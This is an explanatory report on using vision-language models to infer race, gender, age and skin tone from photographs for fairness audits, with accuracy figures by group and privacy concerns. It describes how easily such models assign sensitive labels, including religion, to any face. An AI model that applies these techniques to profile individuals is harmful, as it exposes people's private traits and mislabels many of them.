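# Inferring sensitive attributes from images with vision-language models: accuracy, errors across groups, and risks to fairness and privacy

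## Missing group labels and the use of estimates in their place

To test software for discrimination, an organisation compares how the software treats different groups of people, so it needs to know who belongs to which group. Often it has no record of this. For example, a company might use a classifier to decide whether to accept customers' uploaded photographs for an identity check, and want to know whether it works equally well for customers of every race. The company has the photographs, the classifier's decisions and, for a sample, a staff member's verdict on whether each decision was right, but it has never asked customers about race. Someone has to sort the photographs by race before the company can run the test, which is then simple arithmetic.

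Race is a sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. Other examples are gender, age, religion and sexual orientation. The company could have a second model estimate each customer's race from their photograph. This second model is the labeller, its estimates are inferred labels, and the classifier being tested is the audited model. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images together with text, and can match a picture to a description or answer questions about the picture. It can act as the labeller with almost no preparation.

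### Why the labels are missing

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies, about their attempts to test for bias. Almost all named access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Virtually every company that gathered its own data had data on its users' gender and age, but few outside employment, health care and parts of finance had data on race. A product manager in social media said that people ask why race is missing every time the team does one of these assessments.

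Group labels are missing partly for legal reasons. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives extra protection to race as a "special category" of data, but not to gender or age. Few of the interviewees thought the regulation ruled out collecting race altogether, but their organisations generally avoided the risk, even though most of the interviewees worked in the United States. American lenders must record demographic attributes for mortgages and are mostly barred from doing so for other credit, yet regulators hold them to anti-discrimination standards for both. Companies also fear what a test might find, because measuring a racial gap with no plan to close it may produce evidence against them. One interviewee described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the chance that the results would end up in litigation. Asking millions of existing users for their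 race would also be expensive and could bring bad publicity, so doing nothing often looks like the safest course.

Asking people for their group labels does not reliably work either. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a voluntary LinkedIn survey yielded self-reported race for only about 6% of members in the United States. Those members chose to answer, so they may differ from the rest. The company tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but could not determine its size.

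The missing labels are not random either. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) treats the chance that a label is missing as dependent on the person's group. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the example of job applicants in a field dominated by the other gender, who may withhold their own gender because they expect discrimination. An employer that drops incomplete records from a fairness test then excludes the applicants the test was meant to protect.

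Existing labels can be poor. CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs that researchers often use for fairness experiments, has a "young" label defined so vaguely that Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification*, declined to check age estimates against it. Paid annotators also disagree. In *FairFace* (2019), Kärkkäinen and Joo describe a face dataset for which they showed each photograph to three crowd workers and kept a label when at least two agreed. The labels were still noisy, so they trained a model on them and rechecked by hand every face on which the model and the workers differed. A reference label is whatever an inferred label is compared with. It may be the person's own statement, an observer's judgement or a dataset's annotation, and these sometimes differ.

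### Three measures of fairness

In the formulas below, Ŷ is the audited model's decision (1 for acceptance), Y is the correct decision, and A is the person's group. A vertical bar means "given".

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between groups in how often the model gives a positive decision:

gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

If the classifier accepts 80 of 100 photographs from White customers and 68 of 100 from Black customers, the gap is 12 percentage points. For more than two groups, *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) averages the absolute differences over all pairs of groups. The measure does not account for whether the decisions were correct, so a classifier that made no errors would still show a gap if one group uploaded a larger share of blurred photographs.

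**Equalized odds** takes correctness into account. It requires the same acceptance rate in every group among the photographs that deserve acceptance, and again among those that do not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A classifier that accepts 95% of usable photographs from White customers and 85% of usable photographs from Black customers misses this standard by 10 percentage points, regardless of how it handles unusable ones.

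**Worst-group accuracy** is the model's accuracy on the group it serves least well:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest value of P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) over all groups a

If the classifier is right for 70% of the customers in a group that makes up 5% of all customers, and for 95% in every other group, its overall accuracy is nearly 94% and its worst-group accuracy is 70%.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found a similar pattern in *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They tested the classifiers on official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Depending on the company, the error rate was 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but it never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

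The audit relied on careful hand labelling. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers labelled gender from names, titles and appearance. They used skin type rather than race because people in the same racial category can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries and over time. Such careful labelling is practical for 1,270 portraits but not for a company with millions of customers, so proxies are used instead.

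### Surnames, neighbourhoods and face classifiers

A proxy is any stand-in for an unrecorded sensitive attribute: a surname, a postcode, an inferred label. In the United States the standard one for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation that began in research on health care and spread to lending and advertising. It combines two kinds of census figure. One is the racial make-up of the people who bear a given surname *s*. The other is the share of each racial group *r* that lives in a given area *g*. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a person belongs to group *r*:

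P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are White, and a postal area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is then (0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%.

The calculation assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group, which Osoba and colleagues think is probably false in practice. It also works only where such census tables exist. It is very convenient, though, because the estimates can be used as probabilities, without assigning each person to a single race. When LinkedIn computes an average for each group, every member counts towards every group in proportion to the estimate, so the resident above would have a weight of 0.75 in the Black average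 and 0.25 in the White average.

BISG needs a name and an address. When only a face is available, the usual tool has been a classifier trained on labelled photographs to recognise one attribute. FairFace is the name of both a dataset for training such classifiers and the resulting models. The dataset contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, labelled with seven race groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino), two genders and nine age bands from 0–2 to 70 and over. Kärkkäinen and Joo built it to be more racially balanced than earlier collections, which White faces dominated. The balance is approximate. When *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged the nine age bands into five, the groups were uneven in both race and age.

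Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their models on photographs from Twitter, news media and protests, all outside sources. On average, the models agreed with crowd workers on gender for 95.7% of faces and on race for 81.5%. Agreement on race differed widely between groups. It was 92.8% for White faces, 37.6% for Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% for Latino faces. If the identity-check company used this labeller and its customers resembled those photographs, about three quarters of its Latino customers would be assigned to another group. A balanced training set evidently did not eliminate these differences, perhaps because people grouped as "Latino" vary so much in appearance.

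### Proxies in company use

Airbnb used photographs to find out whether hosts rejected Black guests more often than White guests. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. An outside partner receives each guest's profile photograph and first name and assigns a perceived race. Perceived race suits this purpose better than self-reported race because hosts who discriminate act on what they perceive. Airbnb coarsens the booking records until each one matches several guests, alters some of the returned labels, and uses encryption so that its staff cannot trace a label back to an account.

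Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that in 2021, guests perceived as Black completed 91.4% of the bookings they attempted, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. In 2023, the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%. The demographic parity gap shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Airbnb credits several changes, including wider access to bookings that don't need the host's approval.

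*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta applied BISG to housing advertisements. Meta's system estimates the racial make-up of the users who meet an advertiser's criteria and of the users who see the advertisement. It measures the gap between them as the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two to match. Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals, then adjusts the advertisement's bids in later auctions to narrow the gap.

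LinkedIn goes furthest in hiding the individual estimates. One team holds the race probabilities, and another holds the results of the system under test. They combine the two under encryption, and only group-level figures are decrypted. Tests of two ranking systems found no statistically significant disparity, although they excluded residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

These systems took large engineering teams, which most of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed did not have. Some disliked the idea altogether. One interviewee in hiring, where employers often have the real data, asked "why you would ever do that". A fairness gap computed directly from proxies can also mislead, as Zhu and colleagues show. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) traces the error to both the number of mistakes a proxy makes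 and how they are distributed.

### What a general-purpose model changes

The identity-check company may have no reliable addresses, and a face classifier offers it only the categories its makers chose. A VLM needs no addresses and lets the company choose its own categories. CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a sentence fits a picture, needs one sentence per group. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) uses "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male", and takes whichever fits better as the label. To sort the same pictures by whether the person is smiling, it swaps in another pair of sentences. Neither task requires collecting examples or training a new model. Labelling FairFace, by comparison, took at least 325,000 judgements by crowd workers, at three per photograph.

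Zhang and Chunara use CLIP and two conversational models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT, to sort faces by gender, age and race, and then use the groups to train a fairer classifier. They present being able to define an attribute in words as an advantage. This is useful for fairness tests because an auditor can match the categories to the relevant law or population without building a new dataset.

Removing the need for labelled photographs also removes a safeguard. To build a face classifier for religion, a developer would previously have had to find thousands of photographs with trustworthy labels, and that difficulty might have raised doubts about the project. With CLIP, the company could type "a photo of a Catholic person" and "a photo of a Protestant person" and get a label for every customer, because one of the two sentences will always match a photo slightly better.

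How the company uses the labels matters as much as how it gets them. It can use them to calculate group statistics, such as the acceptance rate among Black customers, and then discard them. Or it can treat them as facts about individuals, such as that one customer is Black and another is gay. Several of the people Andrus and colleagues spoke to made this distinction. Some thought that a statement like "X percent of this dataset is women" might avoid the objections to classifying a person without consent. Another said that their organisation did not consider it acceptable to infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent.

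Errors also matter differently in the two uses. Suppose a labeller classifies 500 women and 500 men and gets 50 of each wrong. Its count of women is right because the mistakes cancel, but 100 people are mislabelled. These mistakes can still distort an estimate of a fairness gap, because each labelled group now includes some members of the other. For the individual, even a correct label can do harm if it exposes something private. Basu and colleagues aimed to prevent disclosure whether or not the label was accurate, reasoning that a wrong label can also do harm.

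When a VLM infers the labels, the same file can be used to compute group statistics and to single people out. BISG can produce a group average without assigning anyone to a category, but a VLM that picks the best-fitting sentence for each photograph assigns everyone to one, and the group statistic is computed from those assignments. Airbnb's designers accepted that someone could single out a few guests by race by looking at their photographs, and concentrated on preventing this at scale. A VLM lets anyone who has the photographs do it at scale.

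## How a vision-language model assigns a group label to an image

A VLM can produce a label for a customer's photograph in three ways. It can score how well the photograph matches a sentence describing each group, it can answer a question about the photograph, or someone can train a small classifier on its numerical representations of images. These methods may give the same photograph different labels, and small changes in the set-up can also change the label.

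### Matching the photograph to sentences

CLIP consists of two neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding (512 numbers in one version), and the other turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. Training made the embeddings of an image and its own text more similar, and those of mismatched images and texts less similar. CLIP's associations with the word "woman" therefore come from the pictures that people put next to that word.

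To label a photograph, the company writes one sentence per group and has CLIP encode the photograph and all the sentences. If **m** is the photograph's embedding and **d**ᵢ is the embedding of the sentence for group *i*, their cosine similarity is

sᵢ = (**m** · **d**ᵢ) ÷ (‖**m**‖ ‖**d**ᵢ‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides this sum by the lengths of the two embeddings, so that only their directions affect the result. The inferred label is the group with the highest similarity.

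A formula called the softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(100 sᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(100 sⱼ) over all groups j)

CLIP learned the multiplier in training, and its designers capped it at 100, the value used here. With invented similarities for one photograph and three groups, the result is:

| Sentence | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a White person | 0.245 | 77% |
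| A photo of a Black person | 0.230 | 17% |
| A photo of an Asian person | 0.220 | 6% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the similarities. Lowering all three similarities by 0.1 would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a photograph of an empty chair would also be assigned a race, possibly with high confidence. The 77% also depends on the multiplier and is not a measured success rate. With a multiplier of 50, the label would still be White, but its probability would be 57%.

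When there are only two groups, the method reduces to a subtraction. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) subtract a photograph's similarity to the female sentence from its similarity to the male sentence and label the person male if the result is above zero. The best of three CLIP versions matched the reference label for 95.5% of 11,299 frontal faces from Flickr.

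### Asking a question

Conversational models such as GPT-4o process an image together with a question and write an answer. The simplest way to get a group label is to ask the model to choose one from a fixed list. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a huge collection of captioned web images that developers use to train VLMs. For gender, they had three conversational models choose from "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders) and "unclear".

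An auditor who can run the model directly can also get a score from it. Before writing each word, the model computes a number z for every word it might write next. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked the model Qwen2.5-VL whether the person in an image appeared Black, yes or no, and repeated the question for White, Asian, Indian and Latino. The score for each group is

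score = exp(z for "Yes") ÷ (exp(z for "Yes") + exp(z for "No"))

If z is 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", the score is 73%. Each group has its own question, so the scores don't have to add up to 100%. A face might score 60% for both White and Latino, or under 10% for all five groups. Low scores for every group would be a useful sign that the list doesn't fit the image, but Onoda and colleagues chose the group with the highest score regardless.

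CLIP and the FairFace classifier also labelled the same computer-generated portraits. All three labellers agreed on 53% to 80% of the images that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, depending on the group and the image generator, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. Swapping one labeller for another would therefore change the Indian and Latino groups most.

### Training a small classifier on the embeddings

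In the third method, which needs no sentences, the company trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of photographs whose labels it already knows. The classifier could be a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the embedding.

Training a classifier adds little accuracy for gender on clear faces. On FairFace photographs, Radford and colleagues' trained classifier was right for 97.8% of women, and sentence matching for 97.0%. In Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues' test, training raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.9%. The small gain makes sense because, as Radford and colleagues point out, sentence matching is already a classifier of this kind. The only difference is that its weights come from the sentences instead of labelled examples.

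Training requires labelled photographs, which the company hoped to avoid. Girrbach and colleagues used the three conversational models to label theirs. They sampled 3 million cropped images of people and selected 100,000, and the three models agreed on the gender label for nearly all of those selected. They then trained a classifier built on SigLIP, a matching model similar to CLIP, on the selected images and used it to label almost 200 million people.

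Girrbach and colleagues' classifier scored 97.2% on images held back from training. That score overstates its accuracy, because the held-back images were also ones on which the conversational models had mostly agreed. On two datasets with human labels it scored 95% and 90%, and they attribute the lower score partly to errors in the human labels. Keeping only unanimous answers removes mistakes that only one model makes, but mistakes that all three share stay in the training data.

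### The list of categories

The label CLIP assigns to an image depends heavily on the list of categories it is given. OpenAI's researchers had CLIP sort 10,000 FairFace photographs using 14 combinations of race and gender and seven offensive categories, three related to crime (such as "thief") and four non-human (such as "animal"). CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9 into one of the offensive categories. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the same model did so for only 4.3%. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, call such decisions "class design" and argue that users need to be taught how to make them.

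An auditor's list of groups may well lack one that some customers belong to. Onoda and colleagues' list had no Middle Eastern category, but FairFace does, so they dropped FairFace's Middle Eastern probability and rescaled the rest. If FairFace assigns a face probabilities of 60% for Middle Eastern, 25% for White and 15% for Latino, rescaling raises the probability for White to 62.5%.

Merging groups is another option. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), 19 people each judged the race of 300 faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and Latino faces "Middle Eastern" about as often as "Latino", so the researchers merged all three groups into "Others". This makes the labels more reliable, but a company that did the same could no longer check how its classifier treats Latino customers.

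### The wording

Whole sentences generally work better than single words, partly because CLIP's training data contained few one-word captions. A sentence also clarifies ambiguous words such as "white", which alone could describe a wall.

Zhang and Chunara tested the wording of the groups on UTKFace, a set of about 23,000 faces of all ages. They measured agreement with the reference labels using the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of sorting the same items. Take every possible pair of photographs. The two sortings agree on a pair if both put the photographs in the same group, or if both put them in different groups. Let R be the share of pairs on which they agree and E the share expected by chance. Then

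adjusted Rand index = (R − E) ÷ (1 − E)

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. CLIP scored 0.77 with "woman" and "man" in the sentences, 0.76 with "female" and "male", 0.70 with "girl" and "guy", and 0.66 with "lady" and "gentleman".

The index is easier to interpret as an error rate. For two groups of equal size with equal error rates, it equals (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy. A fall from 0.77 to 0.66 then corresponds to a rise from about 6 errors per 100 faces to about 9. Zhang and Chunara attribute the drop to the children in the dataset, since "lady" and "gentleman" describe adults. If they are right, most of the extra errors are on children's faces, but the index does not measure errors by age.

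There may be no single best wording. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tried ten pairs of sentences, and none consistently performed best across genders and CLIP versions. Averaging the embeddings of all ten gave steadier results but did not reliably beat the individual sentences. Onoda and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of six to eight sentences per racial group. They used labelled FairFace photographs to help choose the sentences, then tested them on other photographs, where CLIP still labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino.

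### The crop

A model that labels whole faces accurately can fail when it sees only part of a face. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues showed CLIP only the eye regions, the best version correctly labelled 98.8% of men but 54.9% of women, mistaking the rest for men. Low resolution was not the main reason, since accuracy for women was higher on whole faces shrunk to a quarter of their size than on full-size eye crops.

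Most of the problem came from setting the cut-off at zero. Many women's eye crops scored slightly closer to the male sentence than to the female one, but usually by a smaller margin than men's did. Moving the cut-off brought accuracy to 82.5% for men and 87.6% for women. This is a simple fix, but finding the right cut-off requires some labelled photographs.

Girrbach and colleagues used wide crops meant to show the whole person, but some contained several people and others showed someone mostly hidden behind an object. The researchers discarded crops with a side shorter than 30 pixels because below that size automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time.

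### Abstaining, and keeping the probabilities

Vision-language models may assign a gender label even when an image shows no visible signs of gender. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated more than 800 images of people at work with their faces missing or hidden, had a human checker discard any with visible signs of gender, and questioned four conversational models about the rest. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked what the person was doing, but all four mostly answered "male" when asked to guess "male" or "female". They labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Make-up artists were the only occupation that all four models mostly labelled female.

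These pictures have no correct label, so the experiment measures only which label the models tend to choose when they have to guess. If the identity-check company forced a vision-language model to choose, the model would probably label most of the unreadable photographs as men. An "unclear" option avoids this, but it leaves those customers out of the test, and they may be the ones whose photographs the audited model tends to reject. Some models also refuse to answer such questions.

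The model's answer can also differ from what it represents internally. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the internal representation of each image patch with lists of male and female words. For florists and hairdressers, the representations in the middle layers were closer to the female words, but this difference mostly disappeared before the model answered "male". A classifier trained on those middle layers might therefore label some images differently than the model does.

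Once the company has probabilities, it must decide whether to keep them. It can record the customer in the table above as White, or count that customer partly in all three groups, as LinkedIn does with its BISG estimates. It could also keep only the labels above a confidence threshold. Girrbach and colleagues tested a threshold for race and decided against it after finding that it made the remaining labels more precise but raised the share of people labelled White.

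### Visual cues and who gets mislabelled

Much of the evidence on cues comes from older classifiers built only for faces. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examines IBM's gender classifier on a version of the *Gender Shades* portraits. Among darker-skinned women, the classifier correctly classified 92% of those with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. Of the 33 women it misclassified in this group, 29 had short hair.

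This suggests another explanation for the high error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found for darker-skinned women. Suppose a labeller judges gender by hair length alone, and a fifth of the women in one racial group and half of those in another have short hair. It will mislabel 20% of the women in the first group and 50% in the second without using skin colour. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) summarises an experiment that is consistent with this explanation. Balakrishnan and colleagues altered faces one attribute at a time and found that hair length, age and facial hair biased gender labels, while skin colour did not.

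Hair is probably not the whole explanation, though. The 2018 study also tested a classifier that had no information about hair, and its accuracy still differed between groups.

Edited photographs show which cue determines the label when two conflict. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), the FairFace classifier labelled a face with short hair as male even after the researchers added make-up. The label changed to female when they removed most of the facial hair in the same series of edits. These are individual examples, so we cannot infer from them how often a single cue decides the label.

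Facial expression may also affect the label. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tests face classifiers on portraits from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. One classifier, InsightFace, labelled 84.8% of "happy" women as women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. However, the generator may have changed more than the expression. If it drew unhappy women with more masculine faces, that would explain part of the gap.

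In the cleanest test of a single cue in VLMs, Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of one item of clothing in their images of construction workers and nurses. A pink hat roughly halved the model's internal male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled its female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs. The test measured internal representations, so it doesn't show how many final labels would have changed. *StylisticBias* (2026) covers more cues and found the largest effects for clothing, facial hair, make-up and glasses, but it measures social judgements of people, not group labels.

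VLMs seem to use clothing when they assign labels. Girrbach and colleagues compared their classifier's labels with those of human annotators on 648 images and found no case where one label was male and the other female. However, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender, apparently based on clothes, to a mostly hidden person whom the humans had labeled "unclear". When Marin-Llobet and colleagues prompted a model to list its evidence before guessing, it listed a high-visibility jacket and a drill as evidence that a construction worker was male.

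A labeller that relies on such cues will be right about people who look typical of their group but wrong about many others. Zhang and Chunara expect men with long hair or heavy make-up to be labelled as women, and a woman in a helmet on a building site is likely to be labelled as a man. Hair, facial hair and make-up probably matter most in identity photographs, which show little clothing or background.

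## Accuracy by attribute and by group

Vision-language models usually get gender right in clear photographs of adults. They are much less reliable on age, skin tone and race, where their mistakes are mostly concentrated in particular groups. A model can label half of all faces correctly and still mislabel nearly everyone over 70, or nearly everyone with very dark skin.

A single accuracy figure can hide this because it is an average over groups, weighted by their size:

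overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here wᵢ is group *i*'s share of the people and aᵢ is the labeller's accuracy for that group. On outside photographs, the FairFace classifier's accuracy was 92.8% for White people and 24.7% for Latino people. If 90% of the identity-check company's customers were White and the rest Latino, the classifier's overall accuracy at those rates would be 86%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 59%.

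### Gender

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that process sound as well as text and images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is proprietary. The other three are small models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3n, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal. The images came from two editions of Casual Conversations, a collection of videos whose participants stated their own age and gender. Annotators judged the participants' skin type. Elobaid used 120 images per group and scored gender as female or male.

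On the first edition, the four models got gender right for 95.4% to 98.8% of people. On the second, three of them scored between 94.4% and 97.5%, but Phi-4 fell from 95.4% to 48.8%, slightly worse than chance. Elobaid does not explain the drop, but it shows that a model can be accurate on one set of photographs and inaccurate on another.

Three of the four models were slightly more accurate for men than for women on the first edition. Gemini had the largest gap, at 5 percentage points. It misread seven women and one man, which is too few errors to draw much of a conclusion from.

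Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) used larger groups in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*. Their 1,988 FairFace photographs included 284 from each of the dataset's seven race groups, with equal numbers of women and men. They tested nine open models. Three write an answer one word at a time, as most language models do. The other six are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its words in parallel. They gave each model two crops of every photograph, a tight one around the face and a loose one that kept some of the background.

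With the loose crop, all nine models got gender right for 94% to 97% of faces. With the tight crop, the range widened to 80% to 96%, and some models made most of their errors on one gender. MMaDA-MixCoT was right about 91.9% of men but only 68.5% of women, so it would overcount men. LaViDa-Dream would overcount women, since it was right about 96.7% of women and 83.2% of men. MMaDA-MixCoT's gap disappeared with the loose crop, probably because a loose crop shows more of the hair and clothing that labellers use as cues.

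### Age

Elobaid asked each model for a person's age in years and counted an answer as correct if it was within five years of the true age. On the first edition of Casual Conversations, Phi-4 was correct for 32.5% of people, Qwen for 38.5%, Gemma for 51.2% and Gemini for 54.2%. All four were least accurate for people over 70, with Qwen correct for 8.3% of them, Phi-4 for 12.5%, Gemma for 31.7% and Gemini for 40.2%. *VLAgeBench* (2026) mentions an earlier test in which GPT-4o also had some difficulty with the extreme age groups.

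The open models tended to guess a few round ages. Qwen answered "60" for 65% of the people over 70. Phi-4 answered "30" for 68% of people in their thirties and 48% of people in their forties.

A habit like this can also produce a high score. On the second edition, Gemma answered "20" for 98% of the people aged 18 to 29 and was right for 97.5% of them, which is possible only if nearly all of them were 25 or younger. It gave the same answer for 51% of the people in their thirties. Gemma's high score is therefore weak evidence that it can tell a 20-year-old from a 35-year-old.

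Under the five-year tolerance, an answer of 67 for a 71-year-old counts as correct, even though it puts the person in the wrong age band. One sixth of the people in the first edition's test were over 70, but only 4.3% of Gemini's answers and 2.1% of Qwen's were 70 or higher. If the identity-check company used these models to check how its classifier treats customers over 70, even Gemini would place most of those customers in a younger group.

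The group with the lowest accuracy also depends on the photographs used. On the second edition, where the oldest group was everyone aged 50 and over, Gemini's accuracy was 74.2% for that group and 40.0% for people in their thirties.

### Specialised age estimators

A company that needs only age could use software built for that purpose. NIST, the American government's standards institute, runs a continuing test of such software on official photographs. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance in years between the estimated and the true age:

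mean absolute error = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) ÷ n

*FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports errors in age estimates by sex and region of birth for photographs taken at American immigration offices. NIST has about a million of these photographs, from about 800,000 people, and knows each person's age to the day. Among people aged 14 to 30, the mean error was higher for women than for men, and ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

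A gap of a year and a half matters here because the age range is narrow. If each age from 14 to 30 counts equally, software that always answered "22" would have a mean error of 4.2 years. An error of 1.8 years is far better than that, while 3.3 years is only moderately better.

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. NIST (2026) lists six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South East Asia and South Asia. None of them covers Latin America, although one of NIST's other photo sets comes from American consulates in Mexico. The regional figures therefore don't directly measure accuracy for Latino customers.

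Age-estimation software is improving. NIST found that the mean error on the Mexican visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. It also found that errors were almost always higher for female faces. In the February 2026 update of NIST's benchmark, ROC's software had the lowest error of any entry for West Africans, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Demographic differences were still shrinking among the newest entries in May, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

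No single age estimation algorithm is best for every use. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking changes with the weight given to different ages, the demographic mix, the image resolution and the age threshold. A buyer would have to look up the results for photographs and people like its own.

Comparing these products with VLMs requires converting mean absolute errors into the share of estimates within five years of the true age. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a mean absolute error of 1.8 years puts 97% of estimates within that range, and one of 3.3 years puts 77% there. Gemini's share for people aged 18 to 29 was 55% on the first edition of Casual Conversations and 88% on the second. The specialised products therefore appear more accurate, or at least more consistent. The comparison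 is rough because NIST's immigration photographs are posed against a plain background, while Elobaid's images come from videos.

### Skin tone

In Elobaid's tests, the models failed most clearly on skin tone. They rated each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest), and any answer within one type of the reference label counted as correct. Elobaid justifies this tolerance by noting that even trained dermatologists agree only moderately on skin type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first edition of Casual Conversations, next to the score for answering "type 3" every time.

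| Skin type | Always "type 3" | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Phi-4 | Gemma 3n | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 60 | 78 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 | 97 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 32 | 97 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 37 | 96 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Average | 50 | 51 | 54 | 44 | 90 |

Qwen answered "type 3" for 96% of the images, so its column is almost identical to the one for the constant answer. It hardly distinguished between people, although its average of 51% could make it look mediocre but usable. Gemma scored below the constant answer. A company that used any of the three open models to compare customers by skin type would find almost nobody in the darkest group.

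On the second edition, Phi-4 mostly answered "type 4", so it was right for 96% of people with type 5 skin but for only 4% and 6% of people with types 1 and 2. Testing on the first edition alone would have suggested that Phi-4 fails on dark skin, and testing on the second alone that it fails on light skin, but on both editions it mostly repeated one answer.

Gemini used most of the scale, and its accuracy was at least 78% for every type on the first edition and at least 62% on the second. But it never labelled anyone type 1 on either edition. Its correct results for type 1 people were all labels of type 2, which the tolerance allowed.

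### Race

Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave the models FairFace's seven race labels as lettered options, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. FairFace's labels record what annotators perceived, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the annotators, not with the person's own identity. The table shows the percentage correct for the three models that generate text one word at a time, first for the tight crop and then for the loose crop.

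| Reference label | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89 / 84 | 88 / 87 | 93 / 90 |
| East Asian | 99 / 96 | 89 / 87 | 91 / 92 |
| Indian | 73 / 75 | 71 / 76 | 52 / 70 |
| Latino | 24 / 52 | 21 / 39 | 50 / 54 |
| Middle Eastern | 22 / 33 | 49 / 54 | 45 / 58 |
| Southeast Asian | 8 / 20 | 36 / 51 | 19 / 42 |
| White | 80 / 62 | 87 / 84 | 82 / 80 |
| All faces | 56 / 60 | 63 / 68 | 62 / 69 |

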